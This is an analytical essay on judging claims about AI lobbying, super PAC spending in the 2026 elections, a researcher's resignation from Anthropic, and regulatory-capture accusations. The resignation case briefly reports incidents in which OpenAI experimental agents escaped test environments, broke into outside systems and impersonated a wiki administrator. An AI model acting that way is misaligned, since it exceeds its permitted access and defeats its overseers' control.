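Suppose Halden, the hypothetical hiring-software company, wants no audits. The first draft of the bill it opposes requires ten a decade, and the final law requires five, so Halden scores 5 (10 − 5). A grocers' association that wanted five audits and never lobbied also scores 5 (5 − 0). The score measures how far the bill moved toward a group's position, but not whether the group caused the move.

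The third method is to reconstruct the decision from drafts, emails and interviews. It can establish who asked for a change, when they asked, and who made it. It is slow, and the witnesses have reasons to mislead. Lobbyists want their clients to believe the lobbying worked, and officials want to seem independent.

### OpenAI's paper to EU officials

These methods lead to different conclusions about OpenAI's lobbying on the European Union's AI Act. In September 2022 OpenAI sent a paper to officials at the European Commission and the Council, which represents national governments. TIME obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published it in June 2023. Some drafts of the act would have imposed strict obligations on general-purpose AI systems by treating them as inherently high-risk. OpenAI objected that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The version that the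 European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out that approach and gave the makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties.

Text matching reveals little about this change, because OpenAI wanted wording removed and a deletion leaves nothing to match.

The preference score depends on which text is used as the starting point. The Parliament's version was closer to OpenAI's wishes than the drafts the company had objected to, but stricter than the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which had no specific rules for general-purpose AI. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing as OpenAI, so they would get similar scores.

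The documents establish that OpenAI had access to officials and asked for the change, which weakened the rules. They don't establish that anyone made the change because OpenAI asked. OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, whereas the June 2023 text was the Parliament's. ChatGPT also came out two months after the paper and changed the debate. To test whether the request had an effect, an investigator would need the Parliament's successive drafts and testimony from the people who negotiated them.

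### Money and policy success

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009), the best-known study of many issues at once, suggests that money matters less than people assume. It followed 98 issues in Washington over about four years and drew on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. Policy didn't change on most of the issues. A side's resources only weakly predicted whether it got what it wanted, partly because rich and poor groups often ended up on the same side. Defending existing policy was a much bigger advantage than having more resources.

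The main reply is that lobbying may work best where nobody can see it. Baumgartner and colleagues found their issues by asking lobbyists what they were working on, so the sample couldn't include proposals that never got far enough to attract lobbyists. They also acknowledge that existing policy may be the product of earlier lobbying. Bertrand and colleagues point out that much lobbying aims to block change, so when it works there is no change to observe.

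This reply is reasonable, but it can easily become impossible to refute. The Texas Tribune reported in the spring that hundreds of AI bills had stalled in Congress. Congress passes very few bills on any subject, so industry pressure may not be the reason. A provision to limit state AI laws also failed in 2025, even though much of the industry wanted it. To test a claim of blocking, an investigator could look for bills that staff drafted and then dropped, and ask why. The investigator could also compare AI bills with bills that had similar support but no wealthy opponents.

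### The 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The table shows some of the races where their money was most prominent. The general election figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI super PAC money | Result |
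|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores from Leading the Future; about $15 million for him from Public First | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican); Stan gives $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Rogers lost |
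| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) from Public First, in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) from Leading the Future, in the primary; $612,000 against her in November from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules | Buckhout lost in November |
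| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) from Public First | Evans lost |

Bores's race drew the most money, but its result doesn't clearly show whether the spending worked. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote and then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Leading the Future got the result it wanted if its goal was to defeat Bores, but not if its goal was to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress. Public First's money didn't win Bores the race, but he might have done worse without it. The amount spent is also uncertain. Fortune puts spending by pro-safety super PACs at $19 million, perhaps because it counts more groups than other estimates do.

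Leading the Future may also have wanted to frighten other politicians. *The Influence Machine* cites an analysis on LessWrong in which policy contacts in Washington said that members of Congress were being advised not to take pro-safety positions. Vote counts would not reveal such an effect, but an investigator could compare what legislators said about AI before and after the attacks on Bores began. Lasher's pledge is evidence against the effect, but it is only one case.

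Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Many Republicans in close races would therefore have lost regardless of who funded them, so their defeats are weak evidence that AI money failed or backfired. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Stan, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans backed by either side lost, including Marques, whom Public First had backed.

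Some headline figures are also weak evidence about AI because they include cryptocurrency money. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) calculates that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. More than $64 million of crypto money went to the losing campaign against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. By the same count, crypto groups supplied $170.5 million of the $250 million total.

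### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can have a high win rate without changing any result. Suppose it backs 20 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and five who each have a 50 percent chance. Even if its money does nothing, it should expect

20 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.5 = 21.5

wins out of 25, or 86 percent.

White found a real example in 2024. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the crypto company Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates. Forecasters gave 27 of them at least a 90 percent chance of winning and about five more at least 75 percent. On those odds, the group could expect about 28 wins even if the other seven candidates had no chance.

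Leading the Future made similar choices. It spent about $579,000 on Republican Tom Sell's primary runoff in Texas after he had won 40 percent of the first-round vote, more than double any rival's share, according to The Texas Tribune. Fox News reported that the network would back three more Republicans in safe districts, two of whom President Trump had already endorsed. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

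In the primaries that White tracks in *Election results*, crypto and AI spenders got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent. Only 72 percent of their money was on the winning side, because they spent more per race, on average, where they lost.

A better test would compare each result with the candidate's odds just before the group announced its support. A group with good private polling could still do well on this test by picking winners better than public forecasters, without helping any candidate.

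Winning seats is also only a means to changing policy. Brian Roberts, a political scientist quoted by The Texas Tribune, thinks the super PACs are electing "kindred spirits" who would vote their way anyway. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, expects the money to affect how members vote. Bertrand and colleagues faced the same problem of telling influence from existing agreement when they studied nonprofits. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so its votes can't yet help settle the question. A useful test would compare the votes of members who received AI money with those of members who had similar earlier positions but received none.

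### Polls and the dates of campaigns

If a "doomer industrial complex" manufactured public distrust of AI, as David Sacks claims, that distrust should have grown when the campaigning did. Polls that repeat the same question allow a rough check. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans for several years whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. *The Influence Machine* reports the results of a Quinnipiac poll that asked whether AI will do more harm than good.

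| Poll | Change | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, "more concerned than excited" | 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023 | ChatGPT became widely used; AI safety groups published open letters in March and May 2023 |
| Pew, same question | 52% in summer 2023 to 50% in mid-2025 | Donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety work |
| Quinnipiac, "more harm than good" | 44% in spring 2025 to 55% in March 2026 | Leading the Future, Build American AI and Public First began campaigning |

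The timing of the 2023 jump fits both Sacks's claim and a simpler explanation, that people had started using ChatGPT and reading about it. Concern then stayed flat, which counts against the idea that more money produces more fear, though the money might have kept concern from falling.

Concern in the Quinnipiac poll was already at 44 percent before Public First existed, so its campaign can't explain that level. It might explain part of the later rise, but the industry was campaigning over the same months. Judging by timing alone, Build American AI's advertisements could also have turned people against AI. This is conceivable, since Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that industry-backed spending made AI a more visible issue for voters. However, most super PAC advertisements don't mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune, so many viewers wouldn't have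 connected them with the subject.

The reasons people give for their views can be more informative than the dates. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mostly because of the environment and quality of life. AI safety donors mainly fund warnings about catastrophe, so if they had created this opposition, we would expect more people to give that reason. It is more plausible that donors created fears of human extinction, although films were spreading those fears long before the grants began.

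According to Stan, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. These results are strong evidence of opposition in those places, but they probably overstate opposition elsewhere, because people are more likely to organise a ballot measure where a project is already unpopular.

To measure what a campaign did, researchers could ask the same question before and after it, both in an area that saw the advertisements and in a similar one that didn't:

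effect = (after − before, where the advertisements ran) − (after − before, elsewhere)

Suppose concern rises from 50 to 58 percent in the first area and from 49 to 55 percent in the second. The estimated effect is 8 − 6, or 2 points. With 1,000 people in each of the four polls, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 9,600 people in each poll.

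## Worked case: rival claims of coordination after a resignation in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X accusing the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views in about two days. Politicians and AI executives called for limits on the pace of development, and a wave of attacks on AI safety groups followed. Each side accused the other of arranging the reaction. Opponents of regulation said effective altruists had staged the alarm. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replied that people tied to the AI industry were pushing much of the backlash.

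### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclose that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems |
| July 23 | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican) each introduce a bill on advanced AI |
| July 28 | AI company employees publish an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* |
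| September 8 | Coxon resigns |
| September 9 | Parker Thayer, a researcher who has written for the conservative Capital Research Center, calls the post the start of a public relations operation |
| Mid-September | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorse finding ways to pace AI development. President Trump calls fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX" |
| September 24 | Pirate Wires reports that a public relations firm booked Coxon's interviews |
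| September 25 | Johnston publishes his analysis of the backlash |
| October 29 | The Stanford Review publishes its investigation of effective altruists |

Press accounts disagree about the day of the resignation. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) gives Monday, while PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives Tuesday. X builds each post's ID number from the time of posting, so anyone can work out when a post was made. Coxon's post dates to Tuesday, September 8, at 5:04 p.m. San Francisco time. Thayer's accusation followed less than 19 hours later.

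The warning gained force when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. By September 25 the post had 173 million views, though a view means only that X displayed the post to somebody.

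### The July letter

Wang argues in the Stanford Review that people linked to effective altruism managed to "instrumentalize" the Hugging Face incident, the July letter and Coxon's resignation. The verb could describe ordinary advocacy, in which people publicise incidents they had no part in, or it could describe carrying out a plan made in advance. Wang also alleges a "premeditated effort", which would require such a plan.

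Gathering more than 1,000 signatures from rival companies certainly required planning. The letter's organisers disclosed this, crediting "organizational support from two independent nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI". The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, a more modest request than the slowdown Wang describes. It is still unclear whether somebody else was directing Guidelight and Encode.

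Wang's evidence on this point mostly concerns careers and donations. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But FTX collapsed in 2022, more than a year before Hedley became a director at Longview, so the grant has no real bearing on the letter.

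The evidence about Steven Adler, Guidelight's other named leader, is weaker. Adler gave money in April to Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Wang traces that committee's income back through Public First Action to Anthropic. But the money went from Adler to the committee, and Anthropic had barred the use of its donations on elections. Adler had also worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and is an unlikely affiliation for someone plotting to slow AI down. He is also a former OpenAI researcher, which could equally explain how Guidelight reached so many AI company employees.

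Encode's website lists its financial supporters, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This is good evidence that Encode shares donors with other AI safety groups, but it isn't evidence that a donor asked for the letter. A reader who saw only the word "independent" might still have wanted to know about those donors.

Wang also points out that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign and first for Obernolte's. Companies can't give directly to federal candidates, so rankings like these come from gifts by employees or a company's political committee. Lieu cited the Hugging Face incident in his press release, and Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an existing one, neither of which requires a hidden organiser to explain.

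To test whether the effort was premeditated, an investigator could find out when the organisers registered the letter's website, wrote the first draft and approached the first signatories. If they started before July 21, the letter can't have begun as a response to the incident, though they may have chosen the publication date because of it. Emails from funders during the same weeks would show whether anyone outside the two nonprofits was giving instructions.

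Leaders of effective altruist organisations deny that anybody runs the movement. eNCA describes the Centre for Effective Altruism as supporting the movement without directing it, and Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads the charity platform Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader. Their denial is a reasonable answer to the charge that the whole movement was acting on orders, but it doesn't rule out a plan among a few of its members.

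### Coxon's earlier ties

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was a committed activist before he worked on a large AI model. Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, took the resignation at face value until he learned that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology". Newspeak House has reportedly received grants from two effective altruist funds.

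Goertzel also repeats a claim by the Capital Research Center that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He calls the exact figure "online gossip" because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. But private foundations have to list their grants on their tax returns, so the Good Ventures return for 2022, or for 2023 if it paid late, should show whether Coxon received the scholarship and how much it was.

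Even if Coxon did receive the scholarship, it is very weak evidence that anyone paid for his resignation. It came four years earlier, and he then spent about three years at OpenAI, where his salary was presumably much larger. The scholarship is better evidence about his beliefs, since it suggests he was probably worried about AI before he joined OpenAI. The popular story of a programmer who became frightened by his own work was therefore at least incomplete. Goertzel accepts that the fear seems "heartfelt".

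Goertzel thinks Coxon chose his moment for maximum effect and links this to advice from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. That advice has been public for years. If many worried people follow it, some of them will eventually resign and complain in public without anyone telling them to.

Coxon's main reply about his motive, given to Axios in *Scoop* (2026), is that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. This counts strongly against the theory that he was trying to enrich himself, but it does little to test Goertzel's theory, because a committed activist would be about as willing to give up the shares as an alarmed employee acting alone.

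Coxon has also spoken openly about what he wants to do next. He told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* quotes him telling Wired that he might become an independent commentator, or work for an auditing or transparency agency.

### The public relations firm

Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of effective altruism, made the most specific accusation. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the outlet's summary to the Free Republic forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. According to the summary, Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organisations, but unnamed sources said that DEY., a public relations firm representing many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. The summary quotes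 no reply from Coxon or DEY.

Whether this amounts to concealment depends on the timing and exact wording of Coxon's denial. If he made it on September 9 and accepted DEY.'s help on September 10, when he was presumably getting many requests from journalists, his statement was true when he made it. If the firm was already helping him when he spoke, he misled the public about it. But he might have meant only that no organisation was behind his resignation, not that nobody was handling his calls.

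One unnamed source, whom Pirate Wires describes as having direct knowledge, made the more serious allegation that DEY. had booked Nate Soares, a prominent AI safety advocate, in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon going public. If DEY. booked him because it knew the resignation was coming, some people in the AI safety movement had prepared to use the resignation. That would be the best evidence of arrangement in the case against effective altruists. But the allegation depends on this one source, and the overlap could be a coincidence, because Soares often gives interviews about AI risk.

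Some of the publicity was planned. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* notes that the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive on the resignation the same day as Coxon's post. He or somebody acting for him almost certainly spoke to the newspaper beforehand. People who resign in protest often do this, whether or not a movement is backing them.

Journalists could settle much of the dispute by checking their own inboxes for who sent the emails that arranged Coxon's and Soares's interviews, and when. DEY.'s contracts and invoices would show whether anyone paid for the work, since a firm with many clients in the movement might have helped Coxon for free.

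### Why the post spread

According to Ough, Thayer's evidence is that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" amplified Coxon's post in its first few minutes, when X's algorithm determines how widely to show it. Thayer adds that these people belong to the same funding networks as the AI companies, because Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn fund AI safety work and have also invested in Anthropic. Musk, who owns a rival AI company, replied that the groundwork for a "psy op" had been laid for a long time. He later endorsed pacing AI development, so he evidently agreed with part of the message despite his suspicion of Coxon's publicity.

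Early support from people worried about AI would be expected even without coordination. A post by an AI researcher first reaches people who follow AI researchers, and those who already agree with it are most likely to share it.

Earlier warnings offer a useful comparison. Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* notes that other researchers had already left leading AI companies over safety. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's warning took off when so many similar ones hadn't. If the accounts Thayer identified had shared the earlier warnings just as quickly, their support can't explain the difference. If they had ignored the earlier ones and all shared Coxon's within minutes, advance notice would become more likely.

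Coxon attributes the spread to "a question of timing", after several AI agents had escaped their test environments. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major incidents of this kind. The most recent, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and impersonated its administrator, became public a few days before Coxon resigned. The incidents gave people with no connection to effective altruism a reason to pay attention. Public Citizen, for example, a consumer group that has campaigned on corporate power for decades, also reacted to the resignation.

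Thayer also found it "fortuitous" that Coxon came forward so close to the release of Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, which Thayer called the most radical AI legislation ever introduced. But members of Congress had introduced hundreds of AI bills, including two on a single day in July, so a resignation at almost any time would have fallen close to one. Showing that there was a plan would take more than the dates, such as messages between Coxon and Sanders's staff.

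### The case against the industry

Johnston wanted to know whether the backlash was sincere scepticism or a coordinated campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Each line of attack spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

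Johnston concludes that much of the criticism came from, or was spread by, interconnected accounts with links to the Trump administration, AI companies and people doing political work for them. Among them are Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, Innovation Council Action, Alliance for the Future and the *All-In* podcast. He also acknowledges that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, including Brian Roemmele, the conservative commentator Mike Adams, and Jim Stewartson, a critic on the left who dismisses safety fears as industry hype.

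That list is good evidence that people with a stake in the outcome took part. It can't be used to measure how much of the backlash they produced, because Johnston chose the accounts because they promoted the narrative he was studying. Different search terms might have found many more unconnected critics or industry employees. Others could check if Johnston published his search terms, the full list of accounts, and his rule for deciding what counts as a tie.

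*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) ridicules AI safety researchers, as the industry's supporters do. It compares them to people paid to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones. But it also supports regulating technology through the slow, bureaucratic process that produced the rules for drones, so a campaign against regulation is unlikely to have produced it.

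The analysis also lacks a comparison group. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 40 percent of the accounts attacking AI safety groups had industry ties. If 35 percent of similar accounts that posted about AI without attacking anyone did too, the 40 percent would mean very little, because technology commentators often work in the technology industry. If only 5 percent did, people with industry ties would be heavily overrepresented among the attackers, but they might still be acting on their own, since people often dislike plans to regulate the industry they work in.

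Like the early sharing of Coxon's post, the simultaneous spikes are weak evidence because one enormous news story gave everyone the same subject at the same time. Johnston accepts part of this explanation when he writes that Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* probably drew attention to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A null model that allowed for the news would have to test whether the accounts resembled each other more closely than other people reacting to Coxon and Amodei did.

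One attack on METR shows how a critic could have come to attack it independently. Foundation for Freedom Online published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) on September 21, after calls to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The foundation compares AI safety experts to the "censorship industry" it believes grew up around social media, and complains that one of them was a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, whose project ran the Hamilton 68 dashboard. These are specific, older grievances. An investigator could check whether posts about METR used the same details before the article appeared, which might point to a shared brief, or only afterwards, which would suggest that people had read it.

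Nine shared themes are also much weaker evidence than shared wording. According to eNCA, the New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult", the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel", and a White House memo accused it of preferring to save "shrimp over families". All three are hostile, but they don't seem to be copied from a common text.

Johnston describes the growth in support for AI safety as a "preference cascade", meaning that people became willing to say what they already thought because others were saying it. He calls the growth in opposition a "campaign". Wang, by contrast, treats the safety side's alarm as premeditated. Both surges followed the same event, included well-funded organisations and drew in many people with no known ties to those organisations, so timing and funding alone can't justify different labels.

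### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action has some of the best-documented connections in Johnston's account. Two of its directors work for Craft Ventures, the investment firm of David Sacks, who also co-hosts *All-In*.

Given these ties, the group, the podcast and the administration could plausibly have planned the September attacks together. They could equally have reached the same position without planning, because Sacks had been publicly attacking AI safety groups since 2025. Craft's denial of any involvement leaves open whether its executives helped plan the group's work in a personal capacity.

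Johnston calls such organisations the industry's "political front groups". That label is too broad, because it includes Leading the Future, which is open about its aims and leaders. The term would fit Innovation Council Action better if evidence emerged that a sponsor secretly created or controlled it.

The group's contracts with consultants and social media agencies would be much more informative than its list of directors. Its tax return for 2026 may name some of those contractors, but perhaps not until late 2027.

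### The same tests for both accusations

| Test | Effective altruists arranged the alarm | Industry groups arranged the backlash | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Established that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode. The 2022 scholarship is unconfirmed. No evidence of payment for the resignation | Established that Andreessen Horowitz funds Leading the Future. Somebody probably paid influencers to share attacks on Anthropic, but not necessarily in September | Good Ventures' tax return; DEY.'s invoices; Urban Legend's payment records |
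| Arrangement | Established for the July letter. Unnamed sources allege it for the interviews. Elsewhere it rests on careers and timing | Rests on shared staff, shared themes and timing | Dated emails to signatories and journalists; briefs sent to posters |
| Concealment | None for the letter's organisers. Possible for Coxon, depending on what he denied and when | None for groups posting under their own names. Possible for posts with undisclosed payment | The full text and date of Coxon's denial; contracts between sponsors and posters |
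| Effect | Public attention rose sharply. Nobody has separated the effect of organised publicity from that of the news | Officials repeated the attacks. Public concern about AI seems to have grown anyway | Surveys that compare people who saw each message with similar people who didn't |

As evidence of the alarm's effect, Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI rose more in the public's priorities in one week than it had in the past year. The resignation and its coverage are the obvious explanation, but the poll can't show how much of the increase depended on the interviews DEY. booked.

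Johnston thinks the backlash is also working, and notes that the White House has adopted its arguments. But he counts the White House among the main accounts spreading the backlash, so its posts can't also be independent evidence that the backlash persuaded officials. An investigator would need to show that officials changed their position after hearing from the groups involved. There is also little sign in public opinion that the backlash is working. Forlini reports that anti-AI sentiment seemed to grow after the administration began attacking effective altruism, though it might have grown faster without the attacks.

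### Sampling both sides by one rule

A fairer study would start from the event rather than from either accusation. An investigator could collect every account with more than, say, 10,000 followers that mentioned Coxon between September 8 and September 25. One group of coders would label the posts sympathetic, hostile or neutral. A second group, without seeing the posts, would record whether each account's owner had a job, grant or contract linked to AI companies, their investors or effective altruist donors.

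Suppose the search found 300 hostile accounts, 60 of them with industry ties, and 300 neutral accounts, 24 of them with industry ties. Ties would be 2.5 times as common among the hostile accounts (20 percent against 8 percent), which would support Johnston's suspicion that the industry was unusually active. But 80 percent of the hostile accounts would have no known tie. Researchers would also have to count views, because the 60 accounts with ties, if prominent, could reach more people than the other 240 combined. The same calculation for sympathetic accounts and effective altruist ties would test Thayer's claim about who spread the alarm.

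Model Republic could run an easier check on its own data. It has a list of accounts that joined the September backlash and another of more than 80 influencers who shared Urban Legend's links. If accounts on the September list shared those links much more often than similar conservative accounts that stayed out of the argument, it would be more likely that at least part of the backlash was paid for. The next step would be to look for tracked links in the September posts.

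## Worked case: the claim that AI companies promote fear to win favourable rules

Leaders of the biggest AI companies warn that their products could cause a catastrophe, and some then ask Congress for rules. Critics on the right and the left think the warnings are a way to get rules that suit the companies.

On the right, David Sacks told CBS News in September 2026 that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Axios reported in December that he had called Dario Amodei's latest proposals "regulatory capture". On the left, Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* for Byline Times, accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, argues that the companies want protection from one another and from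 China. These critics are mostly reasoning from the same public statements, so their agreement across political lines supports the claim less than it seems to.

The claim is most persuasive when it doesn't depend on anyone lying. Suppose a law costs every AI developer $2 million a year in audits and paperwork. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 20 percent for a start-up that takes in $10 million. The large company's warnings make the law more likely to pass, and its experts help write it. The company benefits even if its warnings are sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues along these lines. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the AI race and preparing to go public.

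### Three versions of the claim

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this purpose. The Alpena News opinion column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) describes a narrower form, in which companies take control of the officials who enforce a law. Its example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. No US agency yet enforces a general AI safety law, so critics of the AI companies mostly allege that the companies are capturing the drafting of rules rather than their enforcement.

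Critics run together three versions of the claim, which predict different things.

| Version | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Invention: companies made the danger up | Leaders began warning once they had rules to gain, and people with no stake are unworried |
| Self-serving drafting: they believe in the danger but bend the rules their way | A company's own proposals are easier on it than the alternatives, and it weakens bills that would bind it |
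| Built-in advantage: the rules would help them whatever their motive | The rules cost small firms proportionally more, and thresholds don't spare them |

### When the warnings began

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his own work on AI risk to 2016, long before Anthropic existed. He links to the research paper, so anyone can check a recollection that could be self-serving.

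These dates are strong evidence against the idea that either man invented the danger to win the rules now before Congress. The evidence is weaker for Altman, because OpenAI presented itself from the start as a safer place to build AI, so the fear helped it recruit staff and donors. His emphasis has also changed. In November 2023 he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and in September 2026 he endorsed pacing AI development. He may have changed his mind each time, or he may have said what was useful.

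Most other technology executives played down fear of AI instead of spreading it, which is evidence against the idea that fear is simply good for business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who runs none of these companies, became one of the most prominent people warning of extinction. Companies may still be exaggerating the risk, but that is harder to test because nobody knows its true size.

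### Anthropic's draft bill

The best evidence for self-serving drafting is a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

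*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill already before Congress. Both require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft has no standards or licensing for them, and evaluators could certify themselves. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and observed that it does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

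Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. Anthropic's draft goes further and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. But Hashim finds it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. A company that wanted only to protect itself would have had little reason to add those parts.

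Anthropic says the draft was incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's published policy framework as a bill, and that some newer ideas weren't ready to include. He also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. An incomplete draft explains why provisions were missing, but not why somebody wrote in an instruction to consider harm to the developer.

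Keeping the draft confidential is weak evidence of a hidden campaign, since lobbyists routinely share bill text in private. A spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) said Anthropic had been advocating the same proposals since June. An investigator could test that claim by comparing each clause with the published framework. Any clause that favours the company and appears only in the draft would be harder to defend.

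The reaction is also evidence against a different accusation, that AI safety groups work for Anthropic. Encode and Transformer both attacked the draft within days, although both depend on donors whom critics place in Anthropic's network.

### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30 Amodei published much stricter ideas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, access for evaluators similar to an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research.

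The change since October fits Cimino's account that some ideas weren't ready, but it fits a retreat under criticism equally well. Drafts and emails from before October 16 would distinguish the two explanations.

A compulsory wait could also help Anthropic commercially, because the leading company can more easily stay ahead if every company has to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return, and that he prefers product liability to government approval. His demand amounts to a test of sincerity, and Anthropic has met a little of it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, note that the company has committed to a 14-day wait of its own.

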